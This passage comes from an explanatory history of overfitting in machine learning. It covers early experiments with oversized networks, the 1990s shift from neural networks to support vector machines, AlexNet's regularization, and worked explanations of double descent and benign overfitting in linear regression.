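for every θ above zero, where C is a constant. The number of trees in the vote does not matter. The proof again replaces a large vote with a small random sample of its members. If most margins are large, the sample will nearly always reach the same verdict, so the large classifier is close to a simple one.

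Schapire and colleagues called their bounds very loose and said that they become meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples. They also reported that Breiman, and separately Grove and Schuurmans, had adjusted AdaBoost's votes to make the smallest margin as large as possible, and that test error got worse more often than not. In one of Breiman's experiments, every margin increased and test error still rose. That data set had only 351 examples, too few for the theorem to apply, but margins clearly didn't fully explain test error.

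### A polynomial and a network on the same data

Caruana, Lawrence and Giles gave the clearest demonstration in *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), where they repeated the classroom example of overfitting with a neural network as well as polynomials. They sampled the curve y = sin(x/3) at each whole number from 0 to 20 and added random noise of up to ±0.25. A polynomial of order 2 was too inflexible to follow the curve, and one of order 10 fitted it well. A polynomial of order 20 has enough coefficients to pass through all 21 points, but it predicted badly between them.

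A network with one hidden unit and four weights was also too inflexible, and one with two hidden units and seven weights did well. But a network with 50 hidden units and 151 weights, about seven times as many weights as data points, also did well. Early stopping can't explain the large network's success, because Caruana and colleagues trained these networks to completion.

Next they took 20 points from a curve that bends slowly on the left and quickly on the right. No polynomial fitted both halves well. One of order 6 fitted the left but was not flexible enough for the right, and one of order 10 did better on the right but overfitted the left. Networks with up to 100 hidden units fitted both halves without significant overfitting when trained with ordinary backpropagation. When the researchers switched to conjugate gradient, which uses more information about the error surface to choose better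 directions for its steps, the networks reached lower training error but overfitted, often in the left half.

This comparison is probably the period's strongest evidence about the cause. The networks and data were the same, so capacity was the same, and only the training method differed. Backpropagation also typically produced smaller weights than conjugate gradient, as Bartlett's theorem would suggest.

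Caruana and colleagues then tested seven larger tasks: pronouncing English words, two parity problems, controlling a robot arm, two problems with a robot's sonar readings, and steering a car. They kept the training sets small, at 100 to 1,000 examples, and used networks with 2 to 800 hidden units, or about 500 to 100,000 weights. This time they used early stopping. On four tasks, the oversized networks did no worse than smaller ones. On the two sonar tasks and the steering task, they did slightly worse, by a margin so small that it took many repetitions to confirm. A network a little too small generally did worse than one far too large. Small networks could also overfit if trained too long.

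To see why size mattered so little, they looked at what a network learns during training. On the pronunciation task, they saved the best network at each of six sizes: 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units. They then trained a network with 800 hidden units and compared its predictions with those of the saved networks after each pass through the data. Its predictions were closest first to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit one, then the 50-unit one, and so on. Stopping the large network early therefore produced something like a well-chosen smaller network.

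### Why did so few people change their minds?

Most of these findings appeared at NIPS or in leading journals. *Lessons in Neural Network Training: Overfitting May be Harder than Expected* (Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi, 1997) appeared at a general AI conference. Yet in 2000, Caruana and colleagues still described the belief that large networks generalize poorly as conventional wisdom.

A widely available guide from the period shows that practitioners could accept the new results and still keep the old rules. Warren Sarle, of the statistical software company SAS, maintained the FAQ for an internet discussion group on neural networks. In *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7* (2002), he cited Bartlett, as well as Lawrence and colleagues, and wrote that with early stopping there seemed to be no upper limit on the number of hidden units apart from computing time and memory. But he also advised that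 30 training examples per weight would make serious overfitting unlikely, and he saw little point in trying a network with more weights than examples when using conjugate gradient or similar methods. That last advice was sensible given what Caruana and colleagues had found about conjugate gradient.

There seems to be no survey from the time on why researchers kept the old rule, so the reasons are partly guesswork. One likely reason is that the discovery had little practical value. Oversized networks usually matched smaller ones or beat them modestly, and they took longer to train, so researchers with a few hundred or a few thousand examples lost very little by keeping networks small.

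The classical view could also accommodate most of the evidence. Lawrence and colleagues said explicitly that their results did not contradict statistical learning theory. If early stopping or small weights hold a network back, a statistician can say that its real capacity is lower than its number of weights suggests, and keep the trade-off. A network that fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well would have been harder to explain away, but most of these experiments used clean data or stopped training before that point. (A few researchers had already seen test error peak and then fall again in simple models, but that work was little known.)

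Habits of teaching and language probably contributed. In *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021), Bartlett and two colleagues note that the textbook rule became so prevalent that people often use "overfitting" to mean the close fit and the bad predictions together, which makes it awkward to describe one without the other. Many statisticians also paid little attention to methods like neural networks and decision trees. Breiman (2001) estimated that only 2% of statisticians belonged to the culture that used such tools and judged them by how well they predicted.

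Lawrence and colleagues, who found the anomaly, did not predict the later success of large networks either. They advised that it "remains desirable to find solutions with the smallest number of parameters". They also quoted a 1988 warning by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two well-known critics of neural networks, that methods like gradient descent deteriorate on larger problems. Lawrence and colleagues agreed, writing that standard networks trained with backpropagation did not appear to scale up to arbitrarily large problems.

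## How far did statistical objections turn researchers away from neural networks?

Neural networks had already gone out of fashion in machine learning research by 2000, when Caruana and colleagues published their experiments. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. Networks returned to the centre of the field only after 2012. When the people involved explain the decline, they talk much more about missing theory, difficult training and a rival method that worked about equally well than about overfitting. Textbooks of the period did warn that large models overfit, but few of those people remember the warning as what drove researchers away.

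The retreat was also limited mainly to people who developed learning methods professionally. *Between the Booms*, a column on the history of computing in Communications of the ACM, recalls that neural networks seemed new and exciting to computer scientists in the mid-1990s, and that the standard AI textbook of 1995 gave them one of its 27 chapters. Banks used them to read checks and detect credit card fraud.

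### A rival with a better theory

Many of these researchers switched to support vector machines, which Vapnik and others developed at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. To separate two classes, a support vector machine turns each input x into a long list of fixed features φ(x), such as products of pixel values, and looks for a flat boundary between the classes in the space of those features. Training finds the weights w and the offset b that minimize

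½‖w‖² + C × (sum over the training examples of max(0, 1 − y(w·φ(x) + b)))

where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the user picks the constant C. The first term favours a wide margin, which here means a large distance between the boundary and the nearest training points. The second penalizes points that are too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. The problem is convex, meaning that the surface to be minimized is shaped like a bowl and has no false bottoms. A neural network's error surface can have many separate hollows, and two training runs may end in different ones.

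Vapnik also argued that if every φ(x) lies within a distance R of the origin and the boundary stays at least γ away from every training point, the capacity of such boundaries is at most about R²/γ², however many features there are. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, that limit is 100. Products of up to four pixel values from a 16-by-16 image give about 186 million features, but the machine never has to compute them individually, because a simple formula called a kernel gives the similarity of any two images in the feature space. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, reported that machines with polynomial features of this kind generalized well.

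The method that displaced neural networks could itself have, in effect, far more weights than training examples. Anyone who followed Vapnik's theory closely had no reason to reject a model just because it had many weights. They could object only that neural networks lacked a comparable way of limiting capacity.

On accuracy, there was little to choose between the two. Simard and colleagues listed error rates on the 10,000 test digits of MNIST. All the methods below trained on distorted copies of the digits as well as the originals:

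| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network (1998) | 1.6% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network (1998) | 0.8% |
| Several LeNet-4 networks combined by boosting (1998) | 0.7% |
| "Virtual" support vector machine | 0.6% |
| Simard and colleagues' convolutional network (2003) | 0.4% |

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks at Bell Labs, has slightly overstated how well they did in this contest. He wrote on Reddit in 2014 that they "were always the record holder on MNIST" (collected in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*). In the table, a support vector machine made fewer errors than every convolutional network from before 2003, though only ten fewer per 10,000 digits than the best of them.

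Larry Jackel, who headed the Bell Labs group where Yann LeCun and Vladimir Vapnik both worked, thought the digit readers in a 1994 comparison scored similarly because the researchers were all using variants of the same learning principles. They did so, he said, because "everyone talked to Vladimir and studied the learning curves", a remark Urs Muller quotes in his 2018 lecture slides, *Deep Learning – A Personal Perspective*. The support vector machine stood out because it did so well without built-in knowledge of image geometry.

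Support vector machines were about as accurate as neural networks on the best-known benchmark, took less skill to train and gave the same result each time. A researcher in the late 1990s could therefore choose them for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

### What the participants said

The best-known sign of the decline comes from Simard and colleagues, who reported that the organizers of NIPS pointed out in 2000 that having "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. Support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods (the last two are ways of calculating with probabilities) had positive correlations. The remark is second-hand and comes without figures, and the negative correlation could reflect prejudiced reviewers or weaker papers. It does show that the organizers had noticed the change.

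Simard and colleagues attributed the slowdown to a belief that training a network required "arcane black magic". They also thought engineers avoided convolutional networks because these were complicated to program. They did not mention overfitting as a cause, even though they wrote in classical terms of controlling their network's capacity through its number of hidden units. Another of their networks was fully connected, with 800 hidden units and more than 600,000 weights. It trained on 50,000 digits without distorted copies and misread 1.6% of the test digits.

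The most direct evidence of a statistical objection comes from LeCun's memories of Vapnik in *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (Piatetsky, 2014). LeCun said that the two often argued about neural networks and kernels in the early 1990s. Vapnik "really believes in his bounds", he said, and worried that neural networks had no equally good way to control capacity. LeCun replied that capacity control mattered less than the ability to compute complicated functions with limited computation. He argued that a convolutional network could cope efficiently with objects that moved, turned or were lit differently, while a kernel machine working on raw pixels could not. This is only LeCun's side of the argument, told some twenty years later, but the worry he describes fits Vapnik's published work.

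Some researchers accepted capacity theory and kept working on neural networks. According to Muller's slides, network builders at Bell Labs had taken up the idea of capacity control, largely under Vapnik's influence. They watched how training and test error changed as they added examples. If test error was much higher than training error, they collected more data or reduced the network's capacity. If the two were close, they increased its capacity. The theory helped them design networks that banks ended up using.

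Jackel and Vapnik also made two bets in 1995. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to popularize backpropagation, later obtained the document recording them and described it in an online lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation* (2012). By his account, Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand theoretically why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, but stipulated that he would still win if he worked it out himself. Vapnik's second bet was that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

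Hinton concluded that both men were wrong, which seems fair on the terms he described. Bartlett's 1996 theorem was far too loose to settle the first bet in Jackel's favour. Vapnik lost the second because LeCun and others never permanently stopped using such networks. If Hinton summarized the first bet accurately, the two men disagreed about whether anyone could soon explain why big networks worked on large data sets, and neither disputed that they did.

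LeCun's later accounts also focus mainly on missing theory. In a 2017 prize lecture at NIPS, Ali Rahimi compared current machine learning to alchemy because so many of its methods worked without anyone understanding why. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that this attitude had led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years despite ample evidence that they worked. He pointed to the lack of convergence guarantees. Networks had non-convex error surfaces, so nobody could prove that training would find a good solution, and people turned to methods with proofs.

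He told a similar story to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in a 2026 podcast, *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?* He said that kernel methods and Bayesian networks took over the field and made neural networks a "topic of mockery", because the theory behind them was unsatisfactory. Mitchell remembered speakers who took care to say that they worked on *principled* Bayesian methods.

LeCun has a stake in this argument. He spent years on the losing side before being proved right about networks, and in 2017 he was defending his field against a critic who wanted more theory. But what he blamed is still informative. If colleagues had mostly told him that his networks would overfit, he could have made the same complaint more simply by pointing out that the networks didn't.

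Vapnik's later criticism was not about overfitting either. Zachary Lipton, a deep learning researcher, heard him speak at a conference in Berlin in 2015 and reported his remarks in KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* Vapnik acknowledged that deep learning performed impressively on practical problems, but said that it had the flavour of brute force and distracted from what he considered the real purpose of machine learning, understanding mechanisms. He compared that work to building a Stradivarius, and practical engineering to playing the violin. He and another speaker also noted that a baby doesn't need billions of labelled examples. These remarks came three years after the networks had won, so they may not reflect what he would have stressed in 1995.

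### Two statisticians who changed their minds

When Breiman urged statisticians in 2001 to judge methods by how well they predict, Bradley Efron, a leading statistician at Stanford, replied that the paper looked, at both first and second glance, like an argument against parsimony and scientific insight and in favour of "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". In 2020, Efron wrote that Breiman had been more prescient than he had, since prediction algorithms had developed much as Breiman had suggested.

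Efron's preference for parsimony is close to the classical warning, but he also wanted statistics to explain how the world works, and a black box that predicts well may not help with that. Breiman's examples also included decision trees and support vector machines, so the exchange is weak evidence about neural networks in particular.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, has kept dated notes on neural networks since about 2000. In an entry from around 2016 in *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* (2001), he recalls networks "virtually disappearing" from the NIPS proceedings. He felt "very retro" for including them when he first taught data mining in 2008, and he dropped them the next year. He doesn't say why he dropped them. He was rather unenthusiastic about the revival, which he thought had led people to forget earlier results.

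By 2022 he had become more interested. He listed three phenomena that the new work had revealed and that researchers ought to understand. One of them, which surprised him, was that networks generalize even though they can memorize random training data. He also admitted that some of his irritation might be sour grapes. In 2023 he wrote that he was also surprised by how well gradient descent worked on such a non-convex problem, and that he would "eat some crow" if optimization turned out to be radically easier than people had thought.

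Hinton suggested in his lecture why experience with statistical data could mislead people about images and speech. Statisticians typically work with fewer than 100 input variables, a lot of noise and a structure that a simple model can capture. Their main problem is to avoid mistaking noise for structure, and Hinton agreed that ordinary neural networks are not particularly good at this. Images have many more variables and much less noise, but their structure is too complicated for a simple model, so the main problem is finding a way to represent it.

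### Training difficulties, slow computers and scarce data

In the 1990s, training often barely worked for deep networks. This was a more basic problem than overfitting, which would have produced low training error and high test error. Hinton said that, apart from convolutional networks, people could not get networks with several hidden layers to do anything impressive beyond toy examples.

Deep networks were hard to train partly because backpropagation, in passing the error signal back through the layers, multiplies it at each one by the weights and by the slope of the unit's response. The S-shaped logistic function, a common choice at the time, has a slope of at most 1/4. Along a path with weights of 1, five such layers shrink the signal to at most 1/1,024 of its original size, and smaller weights shrink it further. The early layers then hardly learn. Hinton blamed initial weights that were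 typically too small.

Many researchers also feared local minima, points on the error surface where every small step increases the error although a much better solution exists elsewhere. Bochman's (2017) notes on the same lecture course, *Deep Neural Networks*, record Hinton's point that the solutions backpropagation finds are often quite good but, for deep networks, far from the best. Many researchers had answered yes to the question that follows in the notes, "Should we retreat to models that allow convex optimization?"

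Even the advocates of neural networks believed that training deep networks with backpropagation alone would fail. LeCun told Mitchell that around 2007 he, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others were "obsessed" with training each layer on unlabelled data first, so that backpropagation only had to make final adjustments. This turned out to be unnecessary, because backpropagation could train the whole network from the start with proper scaling, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, and a few other tricks.

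The statistical advice to keep networks small to prevent overfitting probably made these difficulties worse. LeCun's remedy for local minima was to make the network considerably larger than the task required, which creates many equally good solutions and makes them easier to find. Lawrence and colleagues had already found in 1996 that larger networks were easier to train. A researcher who kept networks small gave up that advantage and might then have blamed backpropagation for the poor results.

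Hinton attributed the decline to computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small. The figure for data is about right. When LeCun arrived at Bell Labs in 1988, he thought its collection of about 7,000 zip code digits was huge. Caltech 101, a standard set of photographs in the 2000s, had about 9,000. The ImageNet contest later supplied 1.2 million training photographs, more than 130 times as many.

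Results partly justified the doubts about neural networks in computer vision. LeCun wrote in 2014 that convolutional networks had been "OK but not great" on the standard benchmarks, largely because the training sets were so small. He had better results on some other tasks, but found them hard to publish. In 2011 he submitted a paper to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, about a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belonged to. By his account, the network matched the best existing accuracy and ran fifty times faster than its closest competitor. All three reviews were very negative. He said most of the reviewers didn't know what a convolutional network was, and one asked why anyone would learn features that they could build in by hand.

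Business decisions unrelated to statistics also ended some neural network research. When AT&T split itself up in the mid-1990s, one of the field's strongest groups stopped this work even though its check readers were succeeding. The researchers and the team that had turned LeCun's research into check readers went to different companies, and a third company, NCR, got the patents on convolutional networks. LeCun worked on image compression instead and did not return to neural networks until 2002.

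Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, emphasize a different conflict, in which researchers who built AI from explicit symbols and rules long mocked and ostracized those who worked on neural networks. This helps explain why networks had so little support in AI departments in the 1970s and 1980s. It explains less about the late 1990s, when statistical methods that also learned from data displaced networks at NIPS.

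### AlexNet and its precautions against overfitting

The data shortage in vision ended because Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, set out to collect pictures of practically every kind of object. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". Many colleagues doubted that existing algorithms would benefit from so many images. ImageNet, released in 2009, had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Its yearly contest began in 2010 and used a smaller set. Support vector machines won the first two contests, and the second winner barely improved on the first.

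More examples reduce variance and so make larger models less likely to overfit, which means the doubts about data did not follow from the bias-variance trade-off. But a small model soon stops improving as the data grow, because most of its remaining error is bias. People who used only small models would therefore have seen little reason to collect millions of images, and without those images they had little reason to try large models.

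AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, was a convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton. It had eight layers with adjustable weights and about 60 million parameters. LeNet-5 had about 60,000 parameters and was trained on 60,000 digits, so AlexNet had a thousand times as many parameters but only twenty times as many training images. Under Baum and Haussler's rule of ten examples per weight, AlexNet would have needed 600 million images, 500 times as many as the contest provided.

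The winning entry left the correct category out of its five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were also trained on other ImageNet images. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error rate of about 18%, so the averaging and extra training images account for a small part of the lead.

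The team worried about overfitting and devoted a section of their paper to it. They calculated that each label supplies about 10 bits of information, since picking one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 yes-or-no answers (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). The whole training set supplies about 12 million bits, or one bit for every five parameters. They wrote that this was not enough to learn so many parameters "without considerable overfitting", and they took two main precautions.

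They enlarged the training set artificially. They cut patches of 224 by 224 pixels at random positions from each 256 by 256 picture and flipped some of them left to right, which gives roughly 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 very similar versions of each picture. They also varied the colours slightly. They reported that without the patches, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks.

They also used dropout, a new technique from Hinton's group. It switched off each unit in two of the last three layers with probability 0.5 at every training step, so no unit could depend on particular others being present. During testing, all the units were active and their outputs were halved. The weights leading into those two layers make up about nine tenths of the network's parameters. The team wrote that the network overfitted substantially without dropout, and that using it about doubled the number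 of training steps. They also applied a small penalty on large weights, and found that it lowered the training error too, so it did more than prevent overfitting.

The winners of 2012 thus agreed with the textbooks that a network this large was in danger of overfitting, but they kept it large and looked for other ways to restrain it. Statisticians had recommended penalties and other restraints for decades, so the winners departed more from the advice to keep models small than from statistical theory.

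### How much of the decline was statistical?

Worries about overfitting probably had little direct effect. The clearest case is Vapnik's concern about capacity, which we know about through LeCun. The other first-hand explanations concern convergence, skill, computing power and data. But people don't always remember or report why they lost interest, and those who quietly followed the textbook rule would have left little trace. The record also covers far more people who stayed with neural networks than people who left.

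A broader preference for methods with guarantees seems to have mattered much more than the statistical objections alone. Support vector machines offered guarantees from both statistical learning theory and convex optimization, so nobody can now say how many researchers switched to them because of the capacity argument and how many because training always reached the best solution. Some may have liked a method that worked without much tuning.

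The available hardware and data also limit how much the objections can have delayed image recognition. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, which Understanding AI estimates were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. At even a hundredth of the speed, one training run would have taken about a year and a half. Nvidia released the software that made such chips practical for general computing in 2006, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. A network like AlexNet could therefore hardly have succeeded much before 2010, even if statisticians had been enthusiastic. But more interest in the preceding decade might have produced better training methods sooner, and perhaps persuaded someone to collect the images earlier.

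## What is double descent, and why was it noticed so late?

AlexNet's designers tried to prevent overfitting. Within a few years, many practitioners were training large networks until they fitted every training example, and the networks still predicted well on new data. According to the textbooks' U-shaped curve, they should have predicted poorly. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook from 2001, warned that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

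Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quoted that warning and proposed a longer curve, which they called double descent, that contains the U. As a model grows, its test error falls and then rises, as the textbooks say. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can first fit the training data exactly. Beyond that size, the error falls again, sometimes below the lowest point of the U.

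Most lessons on overfitting stop at a polynomial of degree 9, which has just enough coefficients to pass through ten points and sits exactly at the peak of test error. The blog post *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) went on to degree 1,000. That polynomial also passed through every training point, but it stayed quite close to the true curve in between. The post concluded that overfitting can do little harm if one goes "all in" instead of "barely overfitting". But infinitely many polynomials of degree 1,000 pass through the same points, and most of them swing wildly in between, so the result depends on which one the training method finds.

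### A worked example in linear regression

Linear regression shows double descent in formulas short enough to check by hand. The model multiplies each of p input numbers, or features, by a weight and adds up the results, so it has p parameters. Suppose there are n training examples, and the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise has variance s, and the signal has strength r, the sum of the squares of the true weights. No method can remove the part of the test error due to noise, which is s, so the excess error is defined as the test error minus s.

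With more features than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Take a single example whose two features both equal 1 and whose target is 2. The weights (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit it, with sums of squares of 4, 34 and 2, and (1, 1) is the minimum-norm solution. Nobody has to impose this rule. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, show that gradient descent on a linear model ends at the minimum-norm solution if it starts with all weights at zero and takes small enough steps. (Trevor Hastie is also a co-author of the 2001 textbook.)

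Because the features are independent with variance 1, the excess error equals the sum of the squared gaps between the fitted weights and the true ones. When there are fewer features than examples, least squares would recover the true weights perfectly without noise, so the whole excess comes from noise. To see how much noise gets into one weight, list that feature's values in the n examples, and subtract whatever the other p − 1 features could reproduce. The remainder can vary in only n − p + 1 independent directions. If its squared length is L, the fitted weight has a variance of s/L, and for bell-curve features 1/L averages 1/(n − p − 1). Adding up all p weights gives

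excess error = s·p/(n − p − 1), for p up to n − 2

When there are more features than examples, some of the signal gets lost as well. The minimum-norm solution is always a combination of the training examples, because any other component would lengthen the weights without improving the fit. It can therefore capture only the part of the true weights that lies in the n directions the examples span. On average that part holds a share n/p of the signal. The noise calculation is the same as before, with examples and features trading places:

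excess error = r(1 − n/p) + s·n/(p − n − 1), for p from n + 2 upwards

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved both formulas for any number of examples, and showed that the average error is infinite for the three sizes in between. With 100 examples, a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, they give:

| Features | Lost signal | Fitted noise | Excess error |
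|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 95 | 0 | 5.94 | 5.94 |
| 105 | 0.05 | 6.25 | 6.30 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The textbook formula for variance at the training inputs, σ²p/N, does not show this peak. At 95 features it gives 0.24, while the variance on new inputs is about 25 times as large.

A case with one training example shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the model has one feature with a true weight of 1. If the feature equals 0.1 and the noise adds 0.5, the target is 0.6, and the only weight that fits is 6. The model will then apply that inflated weight to every new input. If the model instead has 100 features, the minimum-norm solution can fit the same noise by changing each weight only slightly, and the noise adds about 0.0025 to the excess error instead of 25. Error peaks at the threshold because only one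 solution fits the data there, even if it requires large weights. Past the threshold, many solutions fit, and the minimum-norm rule picks the one with the smallest weights overall.

In this example, the error in the second descent never falls below the small model's. The lowest error past the threshold is 0.75, at 200 features. With more features, the error gradually rises towards 1, the error of a model that always predicts zero, because 100 examples give less and less information about a signal spread over thousands of features. There is also no first descent, because in every row the model's features together contain the whole signal, so a small model misses none of it. A statistician who saw only this table would be right to keep the model small.

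### When do larger models win?

In practice a small model usually misses something. Suppose the 100 examples and the noise stay the same, but the signal is spread over 1,000 features and the modeller picks some of them at random. A model with 50 features then captures about 5% of the signal, and the missing 95% acts as extra noise, giving an excess error of 2.17. The model with all 1,000 features still has an excess error of 0.93, as in the table, but that is now the lowest of any size, narrowly below the 1.00 for using no features at all. Belkin, Hsu and Xu showed that the largest model has the lowest error in this setting whenever r/s exceeds D/(D − n − 1), where D is the total number of features. Here r/s is 4 and the threshold is 1.11.

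Their example has 40 observations, 100 features and a noise variance of 0.04. By their formula, 20 randomly chosen features give an excess error of 1.68 and all 100 give 0.63. But the result reverses if the modeller knows which features matter. When the squared weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the modeller adds features in that order, the first 14 or so reduce the excess error to 0.08. They associate this case with scientific work, where people choose their variables carefully, and the random case with machine learning, where features are plentiful and individually weak. The classical advice came mostly from problems with carefully chosen variables and was sound there.

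When all features are independent and have the same variance, extra signal alone gives larger models only a modest advantage. Hastie and colleagues studied models that miss a steadily smaller share of the signal as features are added. If that share is 1/(1 + p/n), where p/n is the number of features per example, and the signal and noise are the same as before, the best model has about six features per example and an excess error of 0.94. Models larger than that do slightly worse again.

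The results change more when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. In another of their models, a few hidden variables determine the answer, and each feature is a noisy measurement of a mixture of them. New features add information about the same hidden variables, and the measurement errors average out. With 20 hidden variables and 2,000 features, the data have a variance of 101 in 20 directions and a variance of 1 in the other 1,980. The minimum-norm solution favours the 20 high-variance directions because a small weight there has a large effect. In this model, test error fell from the threshold onwards and was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. Images and sounds are probably closer to this case than to a list of unrelated features.

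### Benign overfitting

A model can sometimes fit noisy data exactly and still predict almost as well as the best possible one. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) calls this benign overfitting and works out when it happens for minimum-norm solutions. Peter Bartlett had already proved in 1996 that the size of the weights can matter more than their number.

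Sort the directions in the data by how much the data vary along them, and call the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, largest first. Set aside the first k directions. Two numbers describe how many directions the remaining variance is spread over:

e = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)/λₖ₊₁

E = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)²/(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both numbers simply count them. If a few dominate, both are small. Now choose the smallest k for which e is at least some constant times n. Up to constant factors, the noise that the model has fitted then adds

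s × (k/n + n/E)

to the test error. For this to be small, the data need only a few important directions compared with the number of examples, and far more unimportant directions than examples. The total variance must also be small compared with n times the largest variance, or the signal gets lost.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, five directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. Setting aside the five leaves E = 100,000, so the noise term is s × (0.005 + 0.01), or about 1.5% of the noise variance, again up to a constant. The term is this small because training examples barely overlap in the tiny directions. Together these directions add 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 to an example's squared length, while the overlap between two examples in them is random and typically about 0.03, or 0.3% of that 10. The model can therefore use the tiny directions to fit the noise in one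 example and hardly change its prediction for any other input. A new input picks up a little of the noise from each of the 1,000 examples, but these small errors partly cancel. Their combined variance is about 1% of s, the second term in the formula.

In the earlier table, the case with 1,000 equal features and 100 examples meets only half of the requirement. The fitted noise adds just 0.03 to the error, but no direction stands out, so the model loses 90% of the signal.

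Benign overfitting is rare when there are infinitely many directions and the pattern of variances is fixed. If the variances fall as a power of k multiplied by a power of ln k, the power of k must be exactly −1, and the logarithmic factor must shrink the variances fast enough to keep their sum finite. A pattern such as 1/k^1.1 fails. The conditions are easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but much larger than the number of examples. Then, even if the important variances shrink very quickly, adding a small, equal amount of random variation in every direction is enough to make overfitting benign.

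Bartlett and colleagues did not claim that this explains deep networks. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models during training, but even then the features do not satisfy the theorem's independence assumption. Hastie and colleagues add that the linear approximation holds only if the weights barely move from their starting values. Ordinary networks learn their features as they train, and none of these linear results covers that.

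### Digits, speech and decision trees

Belkin and colleagues first tested a model halfway between linear regression and a neural network. It passes each input through a set of randomly chosen waves and trains only the weights on the results. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST digits and varied the number of waves. As the number increased, test error followed a U-shaped curve and then rose sharply. At 10,000 waves, where the model could just fit the training set, it could not classify new digits at all. With more waves, it became more accurate than the best model with fewer than 10,000. A kernel machine, equivalent to using infinitely many waves, did better still. They found the same pattern with small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN), recorded speech and newsgroup posts.

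They also measured the size of the weights, which peaked at the same point as the error and then shrank. In a smaller demonstration with ten data points and one input, the weights had a length of about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000, and the larger model's curve looked smoother. Belkin and colleagues argue that a larger model can do better because it contains smoother functions that fit the data, and that a preference for smooth functions is a good inductive bias for many real problems.

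Next they trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. Each digit had ten target outputs, so there were 40,000 values to fit. The error peaked at roughly 50 hidden units, where the network had about 40,000 parameters. In the 1992 digit experiment, variance also began to fall roughly where the number of parameters matched the number of values to fit.

Getting a clear curve for neural networks required a particular training procedure. Below the threshold, results depended heavily on the starting weights, so each larger network was trained starting from the weights of a smaller one. With random starting weights throughout, the curve was much noisier, but the peak was still visible.

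They also reported double descent for decision trees, but this is weaker evidence. They first let a single tree grow until it fitted all 10,000 training digits, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. The horizontal axis therefore measures the size of one tree up to the threshold and the number of trees after it, and averaging was already a well-known way to reduce variance. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) similarly objects that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity for nonlinear models. The curve might look different if complexity were measured better.

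### Peaks in model size, training time and data

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the peak in the networks that practitioners were using. They trained 18-layer image networks called ResNet18s, simpler five-layer convolutional networks, and transformers that translated sentences. They made the networks larger by widening their layers and trained them for a long time, up to 4,000 passes through the data for the ResNets. In some runs, they added label noise by replacing between 5% and 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones.

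With label noise, the ResNets on CIFAR-10 showed a clear peak near the size at which they could fit the training set, but with clean labels the peak flattened into a plateau. Clean labels still produced a peak on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, and in the transformers. Changes that made the training set harder to fit, such as more label noise, more examples or distorted copies of the images, moved the peak towards larger networks.

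Changing the labels can move the peak in test error, which is hard to explain with a measure that depends only on the network, such as VC dimension, because it stays the same. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error on average. This measure depends on the network, the data and the length of training. They conjectured that increasing effective model complexity reduces test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise test error when the two are close. They acknowledged that they had no principled way to decide how close the two must be, or how small "nearly zero" should be.

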